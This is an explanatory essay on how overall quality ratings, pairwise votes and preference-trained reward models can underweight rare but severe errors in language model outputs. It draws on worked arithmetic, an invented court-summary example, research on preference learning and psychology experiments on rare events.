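# Do Overall Quality Ratings Underweight Rare but Severe Errors?

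## What an overall rating records and how a severe error can lose weight

An overall rating, sometimes called a holistic rating, is a single judgement of how good an output is, given as a score or a choice between two outputs, with no separate record of errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) described such ratings as the de facto standard for judging open-ended text from language models. Developers use them both to compare models and to train them. These ratings may give too little weight to severe errors, which make an output harmful or seriously misleading to someone who relies on it, however well the rest is written. If a rater gives 4 out of 5 to a clear, complete answer that is wrong on the one point that matters, the score seems to underweight the error, but it takes some care to identify where the weight was lost.

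An invented example helps. Suppose a newspaper carries this item:

> The Court of Appeal ruled on Tuesday that Northgate Water must pay £4 million to the town of Ellesby, whose wells the company polluted from 2019 onwards. Northgate had blamed the town's own landfill. The judges gave the company ninety days to pay.

A language model then produces this summary:

> The Court of Appeal has ordered the town of Ellesby to pay Northgate Water £4 million in a dispute over polluted wells that dates back to 2019. The town has ninety days to pay.

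The summary reads well and gets the court, sum, subject and deadline right, but it names the wrong party as the payer. Real systems make errors like this. Press Gazette reported an example from the BBC's research on chatbots, in which Google's Gemini wrote that Britain's National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping. The service does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit.

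### One summary, judged three ways

The Ellesby summary's score on a 1 to 5 scale depends on what the rater thinks a summary is for. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to score quality by whatever criteria they felt were important, which is a common instruction. A rater who cares about readability might give a 4, while one who thinks the point of a court report is to tell readers who won might give a 1, and both would be following the instruction. Because only the score is recorded, a 4 from someone who missed the swap looks the same as a 4 from someone who noticed it but gave it little weight.

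A pairwise comparison is ordinal feedback, which records which of two outputs is better but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also records the size of the difference. Suppose a rater compares the fluent Ellesby summary, which swaps who pays, with a clumsy, repetitive one that has the right party paying. If the rater picks the fluent summary, the one with the severe error is recorded as better. If the rater picks the clumsy one, the error counts as one loss, the same as a spelling mistake would if two texts were otherwise identical. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make this criticism of preference data in general in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, noting that fixing a critical safety flaw on one prompt and polishing the wording on another each count as a single win. The error is missing from the data entirely if both summaries contain the same swap, because the rater then chooses on style alone.

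In error annotation, raters mark individual errors, usually with a type and a severity (how bad the error is), instead of giving a score or before giving one. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators annotate machine translations this way, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. The translators highlighted each error and labelled it major if it might mislead the reader by significantly changing the meaning, minor if it would only make the text less clear or appealing, and neutral if it was a matter of taste. For the Ellesby summary, this procedure would yield a highlighted phrase, a type (accuracy) and a severity (major). Anyone who wants a score can compute one afterwards by giving each severity a weight, which is the number of points deducted for an error of that severity.

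Freitag and colleagues argue that every score or ranking implicitly depends on spotting errors, and that annotation only makes this step explicit. That describes careful raters better than hurried ones, and marking errors does not make a rater careful. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses taken from a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms and a wrong prompt does not make a true sentence false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and then find errors to match it. In the same way, a rater who is charmed by the Ellesby summary may find fewer errors in it.

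### From ratings to rankings and training

A single rating matters little. Developers and evaluators combine thousands of them, in one of a few standard ways.

With 1 to 5 scores, the evaluator usually averages each system's scores and ranks the systems by the result. With pairwise comparisons, the evaluator needs a statistical method to turn wins and losses into one number per system. Arena's *FAQ* describes a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site counts only votes cast before visitors learn the models' names, and it calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry system, which is related to the Elo ratings used in chess. Roughly, a model climbs by beating other models often, and climbs further by beating strong ones. Its leaderboard position therefore depends on which models it beat or lost to, and not on the reasons for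 the votes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on preferences in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs the way people would. Finally, the developer has the language model produce many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards the answers that score well.

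The usual reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It learns from pairs in which a person chose one answer over the other, and training pushes the chosen answer's number above the rejected one's. A statistical overview that shares the title of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that such data can determine only differences in reward. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of those differences from how consistently people agree, so near-universal agreement implies a large gap. But people nearly always prefer a text without an obvious typo to the same text with one, and they would also nearly always prefer correct health advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum use these two cases to show that people can agree equally often on choices with very different stakes. They add that real datasets typically hold just one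 vote for each pair of answers, so the rate of agreement can't be observed.

### Noticing, deducting, averaging

A severe error can lose weight at three stages between the text and the leaderboard, and each stage requires a different kind of evidence.

The rater may not notice it. Someone who reads the Ellesby summary without going back to the news item has no reason to suspect anything. To detect a loss here, a researcher compares what ordinary raters marked with what a careful checker found in the same outputs, or plants an error and sees who catches it. Hosking and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, checking 300 examples for each error type themselves. Their crowd raters, people recruited online without subject training, reported too few factual errors and too few distortions of the source, and the shortfall grew when the text sounded assertive. (The researchers admit that their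 own marks are not strictly unbiased. They are still a better guide to the true error rate than the crowd's.)

The rater may notice the error and deduct too little. To show this, a study must ensure that the rater knows about the error, either by having the same person mark the error and give the score or by pointing the error out beforehand. Many suggestive results don't meet this condition. Hosking and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This shows that factual errors lost weight before the scores were averaged. It doesn't show whether the scorers missed the errors or deducted too little for them, because a different group of raters marked the errors.

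A severe error can also lose weight in the averaging, even when the rater notices it and deducts properly. Suppose a system writes 100 summaries, of which 99 earn a 5 and the Ellesby one earns a 1. The mean is 4.96, so the system looks nearly perfect. A researcher can detect this kind of loss by combining the same ratings under a different rule and checking whether the systems' ranking changes. Whitfill and Slocum give a constructed example with three prompts. Model B wins two of them by 0.2 units of value each, while model A wins the third by 100 units because it avoids a critical medical error. Counting wins puts B first, although A provides far more value in total. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found something similar when it tested four models on Saudi dialect and culture. GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors but did not come first, because its errors included severe single failures, which the scoring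 penalized. The test had only 31 prompts, but it shows that counting errors and weighting them by severity can produce different winners.

The stages matter in practice because a fix for one may not help with another. Paying experts to check every fact helps with noticing errors, but it would not change the 4.96.

### Too little compared with what?

If a rater sees the swap and takes one point off, we can't judge whether that is too little until we specify how much harm the error does. One point may be about right for a resident of Ellesby who is mildly curious about the news, but an investor deciding whether to buy shares in Northgate would want to take off every point. Freitag and colleagues met this difficulty when they designed their severity levels. They dropped the "critical" level that many schemes place above major because its definition often depends on context and they expected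 the line between the two to be highly subjective. Any claim that ratings underweight severe errors therefore depends on a standard for how much those errors should count, and researchers use several.

Expert labels are the most common measure of severity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) had journalists check more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news against set criteria, and reported that 45% had at least one significant issue and 20% had major accuracy issues. For translation, *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) uses a yes-or-no label for whether a translation contains a meaning-critical error, such as one that inverts intent or distorts a fact. The Ellesby summary would fail under any of these schemes. However, the labels don't specify how much worse a "major" error is than a "minor" one. Someone has to decide that separately before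 the labels can be used to show that a deduction was too small.

Harm scales define severity by consequences. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists several from patient safety. The World Health Organization's scale grades what happened to a patient, from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Dean and Barber's scale grades the harm a medication error could do when the outcome is unknown, as it usually is when people evaluate AI text. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted the WHO definitions to medical advice from AI systems. Three physicians independently rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and an error counted as severe only if all three called it severe; otherwise it dropped a tier. They were told to consider medical harm to the patient and ignore money.

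By that standard the Ellesby error is trivial, since nobody gets hurt. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale on which a small financial loss or a brief inconvenience rates 2, and death and complete financial ruin both rate 7. The Ellesby error's rating on that scale depends on how much the investor staked. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades the error itself on a scale from 0 to 4, and a substantial error that would mislead a typical reader gets 2.5 to 3 whatever happens next. The same swapped names can therefore be rated trivial, undetermined or serious, and each rating is correct on its own scale.

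The remaining way to weigh errors is in money. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters what they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. Money provides the missing scale for comparing errors, since five pounds is worth five times one pound, but the price also depends on the payer's point of view. The paper prints one randomly drawn example with a high price (6.34) and one with a low price (0.13). In the first, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error code. In the second, both answers were accurate and one was more formal. The gap of nearly fifty to one is a reasonable measure of annoyance, but not of danger. An obviously broken answer is unlikely to mislead anyone, while a reader who believes a wrong dose would be willing to pay for the answer containing it.

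Ranking two answers by convenience to the reader can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by patient safety. The two criteria also differ in what counts as an error. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, such as failing to mention a critical test. An answer with such an omission may contain no false sentence, and the reader may like it for being brief.

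### Two meanings of "rare"

A severe error can be rare in two senses. It can be a small part of one output, like one wrong word on an otherwise good page. The Ellesby swap is an error of this kind, and the most extreme case may be Freitag and colleagues' example of a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma". An error can also be rare across outputs, as when one answer in a hundred is badly wrong, perhaps from beginning to end, and the other ninety-nine are fine.

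When a severe error takes up only a small part of an output, the main risk is that raters miss it or deduct too little for it, because the good text around it hides it or makes up for it. If few outputs contain such errors, the errors lose weight mostly when ratings are averaged. Studies often test only the first case. For example, an experiment that plants an error in every second text can show how readers treat a small error in a good page, but not how such errors affect a leaderboard when only one text in a hundred contains them.

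Errors that are rare across outputs are also hard to study. A reviewer who reads fifty randomly chosen answers from a system that fails badly 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of seeing no bad failure. Wu and colleagues similarly object that reviews based on samples can judge the cases they include but cannot systematically detect rare severe failures. The same problem limits the regression by Hosking and colleagues, which found that harmful content had no effect on overall scores. Fewer than nine of their 900 outputs contained harmful content, and the researchers themselves would expect it to matter in general. Their result therefore provides almost no evidence about how raters treat a harmful answer when they see one.

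A system's error rate is also a poor guide to how severe its errors are. Wang scored answers from 21 models and found pairs with the same error rate but different proportions of grave errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of the questions, many of which were traps. By Wang's fitted slopes, each extra point of severity among the more serious errors cut their number by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral. These slopes deserve some caution because they barely agree with a simpler measure, the ratio of a model's errors scoring 3 or more to those scoring 1 or more. The rank correlation between the two measures across the 21 models is only 0.13.

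## What averaging and ranking do to a rare severe error

Suppose a publisher must choose between two systems that summarise court reports. Raters score the summaries from 1 to 5. System A averages 4.30 on its ordinary outputs, but 1% of its outputs contain a severe error like the Ellesby swap. System B writes slightly less well, averaging 4.25, but never makes a severe error. Suppose also that the raters notice every severe error and give those summaries a 1. Any underweighting must then come from how the scores are combined.

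### A scale with a floor

If raters deduct d points for a severe error, A's mean is 4.30 − 0.01d. B's mean is 4.25, so B overtakes A only if d exceeds 5. But on a scale from 1 to 5, an output that would have earned 4.30 can lose at most 3.30 points. Even if every severe failure gets a 1, A's mean is 4.267, which is still higher than B's.

The result depends heavily on how often A fails:

| A's outputs with a severe error | Deduction B needs A to exceed | A's mean if every failure scores 1 | Leader |
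|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 points | 4.297 | A |
| 1% | 5 points | 4.267 | A |
| 2% | 2.5 points | 4.234 | B |
| 5% | 1 point | 4.135 | B |

With ideal raters, B moves ahead once A fails on about 1.5% of outputs (0.05 divided by 3.30). If raters notice the errors but take off only one point, A can fail on up to 5% of outputs and keep its lead.

A longer scale does not help if all the scores stretch in proportion. On a scale from 0 to 100, A's ordinary outputs would average 82.5 and B's 81.25, and B would need a deduction of more than 125 points. Whether a longer scale helps depends on how much room it leaves below an ordinary output, compared with the differences between ordinary outputs.

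Averaging is a good way to weigh small gains against a rare loss, provided the scale extends far enough to reflect the size of the loss. Suppose A's better prose is worth 5p more per summary to the publisher, and each reversed verdict costs £200 in corrections and solicitors' letters. Over 100 summaries, the prose gains about £5 and the one failure loses £200, so an average in pounds puts B far ahead. At the same 1% failure rate, A is the better choice if the harm from a severe error is less than 100 times A's ordinary advantage, which may well be true for someone who reads the summaries for amusement.

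### The same two systems in a vote

If raters compare the systems' summaries in pairs, A might win 55% of ordinary comparisons with B and lose every comparison in which its summary contains a severe error (1% of the total). Its overall win rate would then be 0.99 × 55%, or 54.45%.

Converting win rates into Elo points shows the effect on a leaderboard. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) gives the standard formula, under which a system rated D points above its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 34.9 points and a 54.45% win rate to a lead of 31.0. One severe failure in every hundred outputs therefore reduces A's lead by about 4 points.

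On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the top two models were 7 points apart, while the models ranked fifth to tenth were all within 6 points of each other. Losing 4 points could move a model in that lower group down a few places, but the leader would stay first. Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the uncertainty in the scores, so a gap this small may count as a tie.

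A loses its lead in the vote only when severe failures reach about 9% of its outputs, compared with 1.5% under the mean score. The threshold is not always higher under the vote, though. If A won only 51% of ordinary comparisons, severe failures on 2% of its outputs would put B ahead.

### How many outputs someone has to read

An evaluator who reads a sample of A's outputs instead of relying on averages can still miss the severe errors. At a 1% failure rate, the chance that 100 randomly chosen outputs include no severe error is 0.99^100, or 37%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the evaluator needs 299 outputs. That number is log(0.05) / log(1 − failure rate), rounded up, a formula that *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses as a stopping rule. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer, so a failure that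 occurs once in 1,000 outputs requires a sample of about 3,000.

A run of 299 clean outputs doesn't prove that a system never fails. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, a system that fails once in 200 outputs has about a 22% chance of producing such a run.

These numbers assume that somebody checks each output carefully enough to catch the error. An evaluator who sees only the scores needs many more. A's severe failures lower its mean by at most 0.033. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, each of two systems needs about 4,700 scores for a difference that small to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Detecting the vote's drop from 55% to 54.45% by the same threshold takes about 33,000 comparisons, even if the evaluator already knows the 55% exactly.

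Users see far more outputs than any evaluator. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. In a million summaries, A would produce 10,000 severe errors. Much rarer failures also occur at that scale, but *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that a test of n samples almost always shows a rate of zero for a failure whose probability is far below 1/n. The evaluator then can't tell a failure that happens once in ten billion outputs from one that is ten billion times rarer.

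Jones and colleagues partly get round this problem by estimating the small probability that each test query will produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Their method depends on a quick way to recognise the behaviour, such as a keyword in instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and there is no such keyword for a swapped name in a fluent summary.

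Training also relies on averages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that developers train models to minimise expected loss, which leaves the models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. For models trained on preferences, the outcome depends on how much the developer rewards avoiding such an output.

### What a Bradley-Terry score measures

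The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of people choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the first answer's score is higher by g, then:

P(people choose the first answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 100%. Elo uses the same curve in different units, with one unit of g equal to about 174 Elo points. To infer a gap from votes, a statistician runs the formula backwards:

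| Share choosing the better answer | Bradley-Terry gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 241 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1,200 |

This is why the spelling fix and the safer medical advice that Whitfill and Slocum compare get the same weight. The formula uses only the share of people who choose each text, so if 99 in 100 choose the better text in each case, both gaps are 4.60.

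The dangerous advice could easily get less weight than the typo, because a Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably people choose one answer over another. Anyone can see a spelling mistake, but a wrong dose may look fine to people who don't know the drug. If only 80 in 100 choose the answer with the right dose, the gap is 1.39, and the typo counts more than three times as much. The gap is a reasonable guide to importance only when people find important differences easier to see.

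Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when some set of scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities, fitting the model recovers those probabilities. When no set of scores can, the fit minimises the average mismatch, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So if 1% of the pairs contain a severe error, they get 1% of the weight, however serious the consequences of the error.

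Collecting only one vote per pair, as is usual, creates a further difficulty. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a reward model free to give each answer any score would then push the gap between the two scores in every pair towards infinity, because a single vote is always unanimous. In practice the reward model is a neural network that gives similar answers similar scores, which keeps the gaps finite. The size of a gap then depends partly on how people voted on other answers that the network treats as similar.

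### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove, without assuming Bradley-Terry, that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always select the developer's preferred model from those available, however many comparisons it receives.

An invented case illustrates their proof. Two models differ on only two prompts. Model P gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model Q writes the better birthday rhyme. A hospital and a greeting-card company both label the answers, and they agree that P's dose and Q's rhyme are better, so their datasets are identical. But the hospital wants model P and the card company wants model Q. An algorithm given only the labels must choose the same model for both, so one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons wouldn't help, since the two customers would label those identically too.

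The theorem requires a trade-off between prompts. If one available model gave the best answer to everything, ordinal labels would be enough to find it. Real training seems to involve such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while training a model directly on preference pairs. The loss on 27% of those comparisons was worse at the end than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

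The theorem also concerns one developer with consistent preferences, meaning preferences that satisfy four axioms. Together, the axioms imply that a model's value is the sum of the values of its answers across prompts. Some people would object that a hospital might refuse any system that could recommend a fatal dose, whatever its other merits, which would violate the continuity axiom. The impossibility result would still hold, because an algorithm that fails for some preferences that satisfy the axioms will also fail if it has to handle more kinds of preference.

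The proof shows only that an ordinal method can't always pick the preferred model. It relies on a single pair of customers with opposite priorities and doesn't establish how often real developers face that situation. In a small experiment by Whitfill and Slocum with models that differed on three prompts, an ordinal method still picked the labeller's preferred model 83% of the time.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how large the loss can get. It treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies, and training as choosing which strategy to use for which prompts. Because the model can't tell all prompts apart, it must use some strategies across many of them. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the trained model always achieves only a fraction of the best possible result under some assignment of values. In the worst case, the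 shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

Zhao and colleagues give a warm-up example that is close to the choice between A and B. The strategy with the highest total value never comes first on any single prompt, so it loses when wins are counted, just as system B loses a vote because it is usually a little worse, though never terrible. They suggest that checking one's own work is a strategy of this kind. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one direct and one that reconsidered earlier steps, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because a language model made these choices, the result is weak evidence about people, but it shows how a habit that prevents occasional errors can lose votes on questions where the error wouldn't have happened anyway.

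### What repeated choices can recover

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes noise-free labels. Real raters sometimes change their minds, and how often they do can show how much a difference matters to them. A hospital worker might choose the correct dose every time but waver between two rhymes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that if one person compared every pair many times, and chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the fitted scores would converge on that person's values, apart from a constant added to all of them. Under those conditions, ordinal data reveals how much each difference matters.

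Votes would still fail to measure very large differences. Whitfill and Slocum's example of the critical medical error uses differences of 0.2 and 100 units. If one unit of value equals one unit of Bradley-Terry gap, a difference of 0.2 gives a 55% vote, which is easy to measure. A difference of 10 gives one contrary choice in about 22,000, and a difference of 100 gives one in roughly 10^43. After a few hundred votes, the last two would almost certainly both look unanimous. Rater slips lower the limit further. If a rater clicks the wrong button once in every 100 comparisons, the measured gap can't exceed 4.60 for any pair, however severe the error in the rejected answer.

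Zhao and colleagues add that the analyst must know how voters' inconsistency relates to the strength of their preferences, and can't verify this from the votes. They prove that a small change in the assumed relationship can bring the impossibility back. Suppose people choose each answer in proportion to its value. An answer worth 0.2 then beats one worth 0.1 in two-thirds of votes, and so does an answer worth 0.8 against one worth 0.4, even though the difference in value is four times as large.

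A reward model can still learn something about the strength of preferences. In simulations with known values, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the gaps estimated by a standard Bradley-Terry model correlated with the true gaps well above chance. Comparing several answers to the same prompt can also help, because a dangerous answer that loses even to badly written safe ones is ranked below them. But the ranking doesn't show how far below them it belongs. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this distance matters when a system has to choose between an option that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. According to Zhao and colleagues, even a little cardinal data could in theory help a great deal. They suggest having raters flag especially poor answers.

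### One careful rater among five

So far the raters have all noticed the error. Suppose instead that five people compare the fluent Ellesby summary with a clumsy accurate one, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the swap. Anyone who spots it votes for the accurate summary, and everyone else votes for the fluent one. There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five spots the error, but only a 6% chance that a majority does. With 15 raters, the chance that somebody spots it rises to 96%, but the chance that a majority does falls to 0.4%, so adding raters makes the result less likely to reflect the error.

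Majority voting works much better for errors that most people catch. If each rater has a 70% chance of spotting the swap, a majority of five raters will spot it 84% of the time.

One rater's low score pulls down the mean, but readers can't tell from the mean alone that anyone gave a low score. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 average 4.2, and so do scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The first set might come from a summary with a reversed verdict that only one rater noticed, and the second from a sound but unremarkable summary. Four raters missed the reversed verdict, and averaging then hid the fifth rater's objection to it.

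Rejecting a summary whenever a single rater objects would discard many sound summaries. If each rater wrongly objects to 5% of sound summaries, at least one of five will object to 23% of them. When only 1% of summaries contain a severe error, about 3 in 100 of the summaries with an objection would contain one. An objection is therefore a reason to check a summary rather than reject it outright.

Pooling also loses information when raters disagree because they have different needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' pooled votes makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority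 and badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled votes ranks answers by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. When people's values follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, this rule gives extreme values less weight than averaging the values would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that pooling does no harm when people's disagreements amount to the same random noise for every answer, because the fitted scores then rank answers by their average value. A hidden severe error doesn't fit this case, because the people who spot it disagree sharply with the others about that answer and perhaps no other. The researchers also warn against simply giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

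Gölz and colleagues calculate how much value can be lost when votes are pooled. Suppose that users in their model choose correctly 99.3% of the time when the difference between two answers is as large as possible. Suppose also that 11% of users get great value from one answer and none from the alternatives, while the other 89% slightly prefer the alternatives. The votes can then split exactly evenly, although the first answer provides about two and a half times as much value on average. If each user votes only once, even an infinite number of votes won't reveal this difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more answers. So an analyst who finds a 20% minority in pooled votes can't tell from the votes alone whether it consists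 of careful experts or people clicking at random.

### What perfect raters would not change

The arithmetic for systems A and B holds even when raters are careful. On any scale with a lowest score, A stays ahead of B as long as A's failure rate, multiplied by the largest possible deduction, is smaller than its lead on ordinary outputs. For any fixed lead, a low enough failure rate meets this condition, even if each failure does enormous harm. The same is true of counting wins, because each failure can lose A at most one comparison.

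This also limits what anyone can infer from a leaderboard. If A ranks above B, the raters may have missed A's severe errors, forgiven them or penalized them as heavily as they could. A could make severe errors even more often and keep its lead if raters missed or forgave some of them. For example, if they missed half and took one point off for each of the rest, A could make severe errors on almost 10% of its outputs and still rank above B.

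## Psychological experiments on rare bad outcomes and overall impressions

How many points people deduct for a severe error has to be measured rather than calculated. Psychologists have studied two related questions: how much a rare loss influences people choosing between gambles, and how much one bad part influences people's opinion of a whole. The gambling experiments suggest that people who learn from experience often give rare losses too little weight. The research on impressions suggests nearly the opposite, that one bad part can outweigh many good ones.

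### Learning the odds by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half the students read the possible payments and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, without winning or losing anything. When they felt confident enough, they chose one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

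Four of the six problems offered a gamble against a certain amount:

| Gamble and alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
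| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

Students who had sampled were more willing than those who read the odds to risk a rare bad outcome and less willing to bet on a rare good one, as if rare outcomes mattered less to them. Results on the other two problems pointed the same way, though the difference in one could have been chance. Psychologists call this difference between the two groups the description-experience gap. The students who read the odds behaved roughly as predicted by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory of risky choice. According to the theory, people give small stated probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

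In an experiment by Barron and Erev (2003), people chose between two buttons 400 times. One button always lost them 3 points, and the other had a 10% chance of losing them 32. The second button was slightly worse on average, but people chose it 60% of the time, according to *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009).

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children has probably never seen one. People who read about a chatbot's failure rate might disagree in the same way with people who use it every day.

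### Unseen or underweighted?

The students who sampled made a median of 15 draws per problem, across both buttons, so many of them never saw the rare outcome. Of the 25 students given a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never drew the win. When the gamble carried a possible loss of 32, all 12 students who drew the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who drew it at least as often as expected.

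Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that such small samples explain almost the whole gap. When they reanalysed the original data, prospect theory predicted 27% of the samplers' choices from the true odds and 69% from the odds each student had actually seen, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for students who had read the odds. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the odds closely matched what they had drawn. If this is right, most students who took the gamble did so because they had seen little of the loss of 32, not because they had dismissed it. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, added that people who read the odds also learn which outcomes are possible, which samplers may not know.

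Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied with an experiment in which every participant saw the rare outcome. Students in Boston drew balls from two boxes of 100 until both were empty, and most kept a written tally. The experimenters then refilled the boxes, and each student chose one box for a single draw that could pay real money. Only 38% chose the riskier box, compared with 56% of the students who had read the odds. Small samples can't explain that difference. But the rare outcome was a prize of $20 or $40, so the experiment shows students underweighting a rare gain rather than a rare bad outcome.

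Another experiment, which appears in both Barron and Ursino's paper and Barron and Yechiam's, did use a loss. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. After each choice they saw the results of both options, and the large loss came up 15 times. The students took the gamble 74% of the time. In the second half they also estimated the chance of the large loss before each round, and their average estimate was 27%, well above the roughly 16% they had seen. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the chance of the large loss but still chose as if they gave it too little weight.

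This is the closest parallel in these experiments to a rater who notices an error and deducts too little. The parallel is imperfect because both buttons lost an average of 3 points per round, and some people prefer to gamble when they are losing. In a second study, Barron and Yechiam had some students play for gains instead, and students took the gamble about 80% of the time across the gain and loss versions combined.

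### How large the gap is

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, far below the average of 36 points in the original experiment. They concluded that small samples were the largest cause, since people missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of the trials where they chose how much to sample. But a gap remained in trials where the outcomes people drew closely matched the true odds. Small samples therefore seem to explain most of the gap, rather than all of it as Fox and Hadar argued.

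The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 points when both were risky. The smaller figure probably applies better to choosing between two chatbots, since both will sometimes fail.

The gap shows only that samplers give a rare loss less weight than readers do. Samplers may be giving it too little weight, or readers may be giving it too much. Among the studies Wulff and colleagues list that tried to estimate the weights directly, 12 analyses found that samplers gave rare outcomes too little weight, and 14 found that they gave them too much. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description - Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020) tested four possible causes in one experiment. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap by themselves. When the samples matched the true odds, people generally gave rare outcomes too much weight,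 even when learning by sampling. So there is good evidence that people are less sensitive to rare outcomes when they learn about them from experience than when they read about them, but much weaker evidence that experience makes them less sensitive than they should be.

### When one bad part spoils the whole

*Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) describes negativity bias, a general tendency to give bad things more weight than comparable good ones. It introduces the idea with the example that a cockroach can ruin a good meal by touching it, but no food is delicious enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising. Baumeister (2001) reviewed evidence for the same asymmetry across a broad range of topics, including how people form impressions.

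The form that matters most for overall ratings is negativity dominance, Rozin and Royzman's term for judging a mixture to be worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose someone finds losing $100 as bad as winning $150 is good. If the two together feel bad rather than neutral, the loss has dominated. A rater who reacted to text this way would deduct more for a blunder in a good summary than the blunder alone seemed to deserve.

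Rozin and Royzman also cite Kanouse and Hanson's suggestion that bad parts get this extra weight only when they are inseparable from the good ones, like a rancid taste in a soup. The Ellesby summary fits that description, because a reader can't use the good sentences without the swapped names. A month of separate chats fits less well, since a user can discard one bad answer and keep the rest.

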